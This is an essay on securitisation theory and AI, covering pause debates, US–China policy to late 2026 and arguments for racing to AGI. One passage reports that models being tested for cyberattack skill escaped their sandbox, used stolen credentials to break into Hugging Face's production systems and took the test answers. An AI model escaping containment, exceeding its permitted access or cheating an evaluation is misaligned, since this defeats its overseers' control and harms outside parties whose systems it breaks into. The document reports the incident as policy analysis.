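# The securitisation of AI and when states would risk war over a pause

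## What securitisation means, and the terms of the debate

Securitisation is the process by which an actor presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts the need for measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations developed the idea in the last years of the Cold War, and others have since applied it to migration, disease, climate change, terrorism and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Some officials and technologists now say a nation's survival depends on advanced AI, and some scientists say the technology endangers everyone. People who hold either view have proposed steps that governments do not take with ordinary technologies, including a worldwide halt to the development of the most capable systems and the use of force to bring one about.

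On 27 August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a list of recommendations to American policymakers. It recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to prevent China from building artificial general intelligence. CNAS asked only for a rehearsal, and rehearsals of AI crises already take place. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series at RAND, another American research organisation, in which participants work through an acute national crisis under a mock National Security Advisor. Still, an exercise on stopping China's battery research would attract little interest, even though batteries matter to armies and economies. Before officials can take seriously a plan to interfere with another country's research, somebody has to convince them that the research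 bears on survival. Securitisation theory describes how they come to be convinced.

### The Copenhagen School's account

Securitisation theory is usually called the Copenhagen School because it came out of the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Baele and Thomson, in *Securitization Theory*, trace it to a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver, a researcher there, who disputed two common assumptions: that threats exist as plain facts before anyone talks about them, and that more security is always better. He challenged the first with the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that saying certain sentences is an action rather than a description, as when a bride says "I do". Wæver argued that an official who calls something a security problem performs a speech act of this kind. The official takes the matter out of ordinary public business and claims for the state a special right to block the threat by any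 means that will work.

Wæver, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde built a full model around this act in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). As Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains, the model sorts issues by how governments treat them. Governments leave non-political issues alone. Politicised issues are part of public policy, so legislatures argue over them, ministries spend money on them, and the usual rules apply. Securitised issues are handled outside those rules because the people whose judgement matters regard them as urgent matters of survival.

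Some AI policies fit within normal politics, while others may require securitisation. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) class a duty on developers to report large training runs as normal politics, because the drug and aviation industries have similar duties. They think a government would probably need securitisation before it could register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability.

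Securitisation begins with a securitising actor, someone with enough standing to get a hearing. This is usually a president or minister, but the 1998 book also counts bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, and with AI the head of a laboratory may carry as much weight as a minister. The actor points to a referent object, meaning something whose survival is at stake and which has a recognised claim to survive. The referent object is most often a state, but it can also be an industry, a religious community or a local ecosystem. The actor then declares that it faces a threat grave enough to end it and too close to allow the usual delays. The audience for this declaration may be the voting public or a small circle of legislators, officers and officials. The actor also asks the audience to accept exceptional measures that it would refuse in normal times, such as secrecy, emergency controls,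 the seizure of private property or war.

In this model, an issue is securitised through the same steps whether or not the danger is real. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments accept road deaths as part of life. Since September 2001 they have built surveillance programmes and fought wars over terrorism. Saying that a government has securitised AI therefore does not imply that it is exaggerating the danger.

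The founders of securitisation theory favoured desecuritisation, the return of an issue to ordinary bargaining, because they thought emergency treatment narrows debate and strengthens whoever already holds power. Critics answer that some dangers, above all climate change, deserve emergency treatment because nothing less will raise the resources to meet them.

### Claims and their acceptance

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the declaration by itself a securitising move. Securitisation succeeds when the audience accepts both the account of the danger and the need for exceptional measures, and a move can fail. On climate change, for example, Vuori writes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* that the language has grown more apocalyptic while the measures on offer have largely stayed within regular politics. *Emergency measures*, an article comparing the treatment of climate change with that of terrorism,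 finds the difference increasingly puzzling, given how few people Islamist terrorism kills compared with the harm climate change does.

It is harder to tell whether an audience has accepted the argument, and the founders left this vague. Their test was whether the argument gained enough resonance to serve as a platform for emergency measures. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, object that this gives researchers no clear way to assess resonance in practice. A change of policy might indicate acceptance, but policies change by degrees.

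There is also seldom just one audience. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, failed to win over public opinion but won the agreement of Parliament, and Britain went to war. Parliament was what Balzacq and colleagues call the enabling audience, the one whose assent empowers somebody to act. With AI, a petition with a great many signatures can shift public feeling without changing any ministry's position, while a covert operation against a foreign data centre might need the assent of only a handful of people, most of them unknown to the public.

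Securitisation can constrain a leader even when the audience accepts it. Wæver likened it to raising a bet: a leader who has called something a matter of survival has raised the stakes, and will find it awkward to settle for a modest response such as a committee of inquiry. Acceptance also doesn't guarantee good results. After 2001 the United States persuaded allies, competitors and even some enemies to join its war on terrorism, as Vuori observes, and then ran into the limits of its power in Afghanistan and Iraq.

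Securitisation theorists disagree mainly about what makes a securitising move succeed. Wæver wrote in 1995 that something becomes a security problem when elites declare it one, so the declaration itself changes the situation. Thierry Balzacq calls this the internalist view and defends an externalist one, in which circumstances have an independent effect. They influence who gets a hearing and what a given public, with its own history, is ready to fear, so the same speech can succeed in one country and fail in another. Indonesia's experience supports his view. The Cold War alarm about socialism took hold there, but the American alarm about terrorism after 2001 did not work in the same way, although its promoters also framed it in terms of local traditions. Other scholars look beyond speeches to databases, border procedures and ordinary laws, through which officials can come to treat something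 as a threat before anyone has declared it one. Few researchers now ignore context, and Wæver himself conceded that an argument can be powerful in one period and absurd in another. On this view, a president's speech about AI is weak evidence of securitisation until one knows who listened and what changed afterwards.

### Danger to a nation and danger to humanity

Most securitisation concerns a state or a comparable group. Such groups easily see each other as threats, whereas someone speaking for all humanity has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver reconsidered this pattern in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009) and asked whether they had overlooked securitisation on a larger scale. They used the term macrosecuritisation for cases in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, up to the whole of humanity. They proposed four cases: the Cold War, the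 campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the global war on terrorism. A macrosecuritisation that takes hold can absorb smaller fears, as the Cold War did with regional quarrels in Asia.

Speakers have made both kinds of claim about AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay that presents China as the main danger to the "free world". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American texts and statements and found that technical and scientific bodies mostly spoke for humanity, while security and defence bodies spoke of adversaries. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points to an essay in which Dario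 Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes both kinds of claim, warning that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and that AI could escape human control. Bauschard considers this a contradiction, but both dangers could be real, even though their remedies conflict.

| | The nation in danger | Humanity in danger |
|---|---|---|
| Usual speakers | Security commissions, defence bodies, some technologists | Scientific and technical organisations |
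| Threat | A rival's lead in AI | Loss of control over AI, or its catastrophic misuse |
| Audience | One country's officials, legislators and voters | Several governments at once |
| Measures | A faster national programme, secrecy, export controls, sabotage of the rival | Shared limits, inspection, some loss of sovereignty |

Vuori explains that the measures differ because a state can usually meet a national threat alone or with its allies, but no state can remove a global threat by itself. Campaigners against nuclear weapons concluded that governments would have to surrender part of their sovereignty, which national security normally strengthens. Most countries also have laws on national emergencies, whereas no world authority can declare an emergency with legal force. An international declaration of a climate emergency recognises a danger but gives no official any new powers.

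The two sets of measures sometimes coincide. If a government protects its citizens by making developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, it protects foreigners too. If it makes laboratories guard their models against Chinese theft, terrorists will also find the models harder to steal. The measures conflict when a government mainly fears its rival. It will then want to go faster or hold China back, whereas a government that fears the technology has to ask everyone to slow down, itself included. According to the political scientist Nathan Sears, whose work Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw on, this sort of great-power rivalry is the main reason earlier attempts to securitise on humanity's behalf have failed.

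### The AI and strategic terms

A pause, or moratorium, is an agreed or imposed halt to, or cap on, the development of the most capable AI systems. One country could pause alone, but much of the debate is about whether others would follow. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues that if the United States is considering a slowdown, it also has to secure matching restraint from China.

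Proposals for a pause differ in what they aim to hold back. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence would far exceed people in all strategically important abilities, such as weapons research, cyber operations and campaign planning. A rival with AGI might resemble a country that had suddenly acquired a large, cheap skilled workforce. A rival with superintelligence might be able to do things nobody else could defend against, which is why the more drastic proposals tend to focus on superintelligence. Both would need compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Compute matters to any plan for a pause because it is physical. Inspectors can count chips and aircraft can bomb data centres, but neither can do much to stop developers from finding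 better algorithms.

Strategists distinguish preemptive attacks from preventive ones. A state attacks preemptively when it believes a rival is about to strike. In a preventive attack, the rival is growing stronger, and the attacker would rather fight now than face it, or give way to it, later. Writers on AI often blur the two. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that a country close to a transformative system might provoke a "preemptive" strike on its data centres by states that fear an insurmountable advantage. By the usual definitions that strike would be preventive, since a training run does not mean that an attack is about to begin. The distinction matters because an attacker who fears a future advantage normally has months in which to negotiate, and has to explain why it did not use them.

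### Three routes from a pause to conflict

If most of the large powers agree to pause AI development and one refuses, the others may try to force the pause on it. The refusing state has broken no promise. It may doubt the danger, or believe that a pause would keep it in second place permanently. If the others let it continue, their own restraint may give it the lead. They could instead coerce it with sanctions, sabotage or bombing. Appeals to the survival of humanity will not settle the matter, because the refusing state is an audience that has already rejected that claim.

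Parties to an agreement may also dispute whether one of them has breached it. The accused state accepted the rules, so the others can hold it to them, but they need proof. The dispute would centre on verification, the means by which the parties check that everyone is keeping the agreement. A member that notices unusual activity at a foreign data centre has to persuade the rest that the activity is a forbidden training run and not permitted work. If it misreads the activity and punishes the other side, it may start a war over a breach that never happened.

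War could also start with no agreement in force. A state that expects its rival to reach AGI or superintelligence might attack to stop the work, imposing a pause by force. The exercise that CNAS recommends concerns such a decision, if the intervention were military. With no treaty defining what China may not build and no inspectors to confirm how close it had come, American leaders would have to rely on their own intelligence estimates and on whatever their enabling audience had accepted about the threat. Talks about a pause would not necessarily lower the risk. A government that expects a cap next year has a reason to finish its most ambitious system this year, and a rival that sees this has a reason to act before the system is finished.

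## How governments came to treat AI as a security matter

Governments described AI as a source of national power several years before most of their citizens had used it. In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, in which it called AI a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. Six weeks later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Neither the State Council nor Putin was declaring an emergency. The Chinese plan consisted mostly of research priorities, training programmes and help for companies, and ministries and provinces carried it out through their normal budgets.

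American officials took the plan as a challenge. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commissioners reported in March 2021 that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. They thought the country's military and technological lead was in danger and advised staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

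The Biden administration soon decided that a two-generation lead was too small. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies, including advanced chips. On 7 October the Commerce Department began requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the most powerful AI chips or the machines for making them. Americans also needed a licence to help Chinese factories produce advanced chips. The department justified the rules by saying the chips would help China modernise its armed forces, design weapons of mass destruction and watch its own citizens.

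The department needed few people's agreement to impose the rules. It used powers that Congress had granted in 2018, put the rules into force within two weeks and took public comments afterwards. Allies were harder to persuade, but Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make machines that advanced chip factories need, announced their own controls in 2023. American pressure contributed, but both governments gave up sales to a large customer, which is better evidence that they accepted the security argument than any speech in Washington.

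### Warnings on behalf of humanity

The claim that AI endangers everyone reached governments in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made the technology familiar. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. If they refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

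The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk followed in May. It named no specific measures, which made it easier to sign. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who founded modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament that September.

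Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the warnings by hosting a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, through misuse or problems of control. No other official text on the danger had such wide support, but the signatories committed themselves only to further summits and shared research. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test models.

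Two days before the summit, President Biden had issued an executive order that went a little further. It required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The models covered by the order included any that could evade human control through deception. Scientists had voiced this fear on humanity's behalf, and it now entered American law through a wartime statute, though the only result was a reporting requirement. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

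The European Union wrote a similar concern into ordinary legislation. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the preamble lists failures of human control among them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

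### National rivalry returns to the front

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made its top annual recommendation that Congress fund a programme to race to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department's highest priority for supplies to AI projects. No official American body had come closer to a full securitising move, as the proposal named a rival and offered a remedy modelled on a wartime programme. Congress, the audience for this move, did not create the programme.

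At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as the use of AI to help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gave the institute a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office. Despite the new name, the institute continued to work on dangers to humanity as well as to the nation. It kept its research on loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. It gained no power to compel companies to do anything. In June 2025 the Trump administration also dropped "safety" from the American institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards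 and Innovation.

Trump revived the comparison with the atomic bomb in November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and described it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. He told the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, and to train AI models on the data for research in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Unlike the Manhattan Project, which was secret and had priority for scarce materials, the Genesis Mission has public goals and corporate partners, and its funding depends on what Congress appropriates. It also aims to speed up science, whereas the commission had called for a race to AGI.

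### China's official language

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so an official who uses it may be talking about a faulty product, a foreign threat or a danger to the Communist Party's rule. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to ensure that its output follows "core socialist values" and does not endanger national security. The authorities enforce these rules through registration and testing, as they do with other media.

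Abroad, China's leaders more often present AI as a concern for all of humanity. In October 2023 Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative to keep AI always under human control. At a Politburo study session in April 2025 he said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. He told the same meeting that China must master the core technology, including advanced chips, by its own efforts. Chinese statements easily combine the two aims because officials present American controls as the obstacle to both.

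On 16 November 2026, after the United States had signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of all humanity and objected to drawing lines by ideology or forming closed, exclusive groups (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, China News Service). China is behind in chips, so it has an obvious interest in taking this position. It may well mean what it says about human control, but it gives up little by saying it, and Beijing has not announced any accompanying limit on its own most capable systems.

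### Washington stops its own companies

Until 2026 the strongest American measures applied to foreigners, but that year the government turned to domestic companies. In February the Defense Department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Officials normally reserve that label for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic challenged the move in court.

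A few months later, officials began to decide which models the public could use. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes two months in which the administration restricted the most advanced systems and released them selectively, with few rules and little openness. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had worried them in Anthropic's models.

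Export controls concern what foreigners may obtain, so the legal basis for these steps was a danger to the nation. Few people had to accept this claim, since no legislature voted and the companies complied. Officials had in effect briefly paused the release of particular models, but they had not stopped anyone from training the next ones.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that a restriction on releases could not have prevented. The company had been testing two models for skill at cyberattacks inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research system that OpenAI never meant to sell. By Nolan's account, the models broke out of the sandbox and found a previously unknown flaw that gave them access to the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits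 to enter the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took the answers to the test they were taking.

Nobody has suggested that the models were trying to do more than cheat in an exam. Their method was more worrying, because it required a chain of steps that would take a skilled intruder some effort, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The company detected and contained the intrusion by itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days later, then shut down the research model and blocked its staff from accessing it. According to Nolan, several outside experts thought the episode might have crossed the "critical" threshold at which OpenAI had promised to stop development until it had better controls. OpenAI did not confirm that it had.

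On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. They mainly feared AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

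The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that those he had spoken to wanted the ability to pause rather than a pause itself. That would require verification, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. By the standards of securitisation theory this was a cautious move, because the signatories declared a grave danger to everyone but asked for research and preparation, which any government could fund from its normal budget.

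Bernie Sanders, the independent Vermont senator, asked for much more in a letter of 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Sanders (2026) described the statement as a call for "a pause button" and told them to press it. He reported that Anthropic and Meta had reviewed their records after the Hugging Face affair and found that their models had escaped control in similar ways. He also cited the first use of AI to create new viruses.

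Sanders based most of his argument on the companies' own statements. Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause whenever its ability to build models outran its safety procedures. In 2025 Meta had said it would stop developing a model that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce, and OpenAI had made a similar pledge. Sanders argued that the time had come to act on these pledges. He quoted the head of the CIA, who had called AI models "akin to digital nuclear weapons" and "almost like a doomsday device". He wrote that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did not.

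Senator Sanders's letter binds nobody, and he was then in the minority. But it does expose a weakness in the pledges, since each company decides for itself whether it has crossed its own line. The CIA director's remark is harder to interpret, because someone who calls a technology a doomsday device could be asking for either a worldwide halt or a larger American arsenal.

### The Washington summit and the exchange due in November

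American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese government announced an AI dialogue after the visit, but the American government at first issued no matching statement, according to *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

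By September Washington was the one pressing for cooperation on AI. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion. China's Commerce Ministry counted these talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Using the trade negotiations suited both governments because their negotiators already met regularly and could add AI without creating a new institution.

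Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, made the arrangement official. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes as its seventh item a China-U.S. AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

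The White House called the same arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The dialogue therefore covers today's systems and is not a negotiation about machines that would far exceed people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's list uses only "AI".

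Some commentators compared the channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz points out that neither government had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the public still did not know who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Hugging Face break-in suggests that warnings could also come late, because OpenAI took days to realise that its own models were responsible, and a government cannot warn a rival about an incident it has not heard of.

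It is uncertain whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* by the Chinese financial newswire 华尔街见闻. Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes his plan for a dialogue in Shenzhen where the two countries would share methods of testing models and set up the alert channel.

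Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi urged closer coordination against the security risks of AI so that it would always remain under human control, and Trump spoke of cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The account does not mention a session of the two countries' AI dialogue. Five days later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the next exchange as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a session, or any results from one, by early December.

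After returning to Washington from the leaders' meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. He ranked this among the trip's main achievements (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but only the American side has described it. The Chinese account includes Xi's general appeal for human control but does not mention military operations. At the end of November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

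Rivalry continued through all of this. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) counts three meetings between the two leaders in 2026, with a fourth expected in Miami in December, and describes both their warmth and new friction over AI chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls again, extending them to data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). No known agreement between the two men would limit the AI that either country may train.

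### Which measures were exceptional

Most of the AI measures governments have taken in the name of security would be acceptable in normal politics. The table sorts the main measures by what officials said was in danger and how far each departed from the usual rules.

| Measure | Said to be in danger | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|
| China's plan of 2017; the Genesis Mission | National strength | Industrial policy |
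| US chip controls, from 2022 | The American military lead | Trade law, used on an unusual scale |
| US reporting duty, 2023–25 | The nation and, in part, human control of AI | Regulation, under a wartime statute |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The public and the nation | Ordinary administration |
| Supply-chain label for Anthropic, 2026 | The armed forces' freedom of action | Exceptional |
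| Suspension and delay of AI models, 2026 | National security | Exceptional |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Both countries | Ordinary diplomacy |

The chip controls are the hardest to classify. They were meant to hold back a whole sector of another great power's economy in peacetime, which is far from normal trade policy. Yet Washington has also bargained over them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the proceeds, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed such chips decided its survival. Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few.

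The suspensions of 2026 can more plausibly be called exceptional. A government can halt a product within normal politics, as aviation regulators do when they ground an aircraft, but those regulators apply published standards and have to give their reasons. Officials had published few rules for the decisions that Anthropic and OpenAI faced. The supply-chain label was exceptional because the Defense Department used a tool meant for foreign adversaries against an American company in a dispute over contract terms. Critics of the security frame see such episodes as its natural result.

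No government has yet taken an exceptional measure on the ground that AI threatens humanity, but several have accepted that danger as a reason for ordinary measures. The Bletchley signatories did so in a declaration, the European Union in law, and Biden in an executive order that lasted fifteen months. A worldwide pause would need the consent of Trump and Xi, whose positions are further apart. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report on the Washington summit, while Xi insists, in general terms, on human control of AI. If Trump wanted to use force abroad to impose a pause, he would therefore have to persuade his officials of a danger he has so far denied, or present a rival's progress as a danger to the United States. Washington has accepted the second argument as grounds for action since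 2022.

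## The case for reaching advanced AI first

Some American strategists and technologists believe that if China built AGI first, the United States could lose its security and perhaps its independence. They want the United States to build it first, and they distrust any pause that might prevent that. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is the founding statement of this view. Supporters argue that AGI would bring decisive military and economic power, that China's government would abuse that power, and that nobody could trust Beijing to keep to a pause. They add that a country far enough ahead would have time to make its systems safe.

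### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on how many tenfold increases in computing power and algorithmic efficiency there had been between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. Over those four years, he estimated, models went from the level of a preschool child to that of a bright high school student. He expected a similar jump by 2027 and thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by then. Companies could run millions of copies of such a system to improve AI itself, make a decade of progress in a year or less, and reach superintelligence.

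If progress speeds up in this way, a country that starts a few months ahead may finish with weapons its rival cannot match. Aschenbrenner compared the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with far newer equipment destroyed a large Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. He also claimed that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. A commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that if this is right, the first country with AGI would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or annex territory. The commentary is unsure that this would happen, since nuclear arsenals might turn out to be hard for AI to neutralise.

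The fear of abuse rests on the observation that dictatorships have always needed large numbers of people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and that those people can refuse. Anthropic argued in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* (2026) that powerful AI may remove this limit and allow automated repression on a far greater scale. The company therefore counts a lead by the Chinese Communist Party among the greatest threats to a good outcome. Others worry about influence abroad. In a June 2026 report on Chinese AI systems, CNAS warned that countries that adopt cheap Chinese models become dependent on them, which gives Beijing leverage even if nobody there sets out to use it.

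For this argument to hold, the United States only has to be safer with advanced AI than China would be. That is a reasonable claim because American leaders face courts and elections, but the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over mass domestic surveillance shows that American officials also want to use AI in ways that others consider abusive.

Aschenbrenner thought a large lead would help a country develop advanced AI safely. He believed engineers could learn to control systems cleverer than themselves, but could easily fail if they had to rush. A lead of one or two years, unlike one of two months, would let a country slow down for several months at the most dangerous stage. He dismissed a safety treaty between close rivals as fanciful, because any government that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see what it could gain by breaking out, and would expect the other side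 to see the same. He wanted the United States to secure its lead first and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits, a deal modelled on the bargain behind nuclear non-proliferation.

### How his forecasts and proposals stand

The technical forecast has held up well so far, though its date has not arrived. Models now far exceed the high-school level of 2023. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. Aschenbrenner also predicted that single computing clusters would cost more than a trillion dollars by 2030. Nobody has built anything near that size, but in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre programme. Spending on it has lagged well behind the announcement.

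He has so far been less accurate about Washington. He expected the government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading researchers working under military-grade security, but Congress has not created one. The officials who held back Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026 acted somewhat as he predicted, because they refused to leave decisions about the most capable systems to private companies, but those companies continued to run the research.

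His main practical demand was that laboratories protect their models and methods from Chinese spies. Almost a year after the essay appeared, a report that had circulated in the Trump White House concluded that none of the new American data centres was safe from Chinese espionage, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. He also wanted the largest clusters built in the United States rather than in Gulf monarchies. In May 2025 the Trump administration instead backed a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States.

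The American lead is currently a matter of months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the leading models. By Aschenbrenner's own standard, that is too short to allow much caution, which is a problem for his argument about safety. His advice for now therefore amounts to going faster and hoping the lead widens.

### The argument that China would cheat

In July 2026 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank long sceptical of arms control, published a detailed argument against trusting a pause. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give two reasons why China would want a treaty. The first is that American courts and regulators would make American companies obey it, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. The second is that China is behind in both models and chips,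 so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down.

They draw three comparisons with the past. Germany rearmed in breach of the Treaty of Versailles, and the other parties knew but lacked the political will to respond. The Soviet Union had a very poor record of keeping its arms control agreements, while American institutions ruled out cheating by the United States. Under Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953, countries received nuclear technology and training for civilian purposes, and some of it ended up in weapons programmes.

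Dodge and Hochberg expect AI to be harder to police than any of these, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would find no change in it. They call meaningful verification against a hostile regime "almost impossible". Instead of a treaty, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people, which would not require Beijing's consent. They cite estimates that the Western hold on these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

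Defenders of arms control have an established reply from Paul Nitze, who negotiated with the Soviet Union for President Reagan. Nitze held that a treaty can miss small violations as long as it reveals any militarily significant one early enough for the other side to respond. A few hundred hidden chips would not win a race to superintelligence, and a data centre that could win it might draw as much electricity as a city, which would make it hard to hide.

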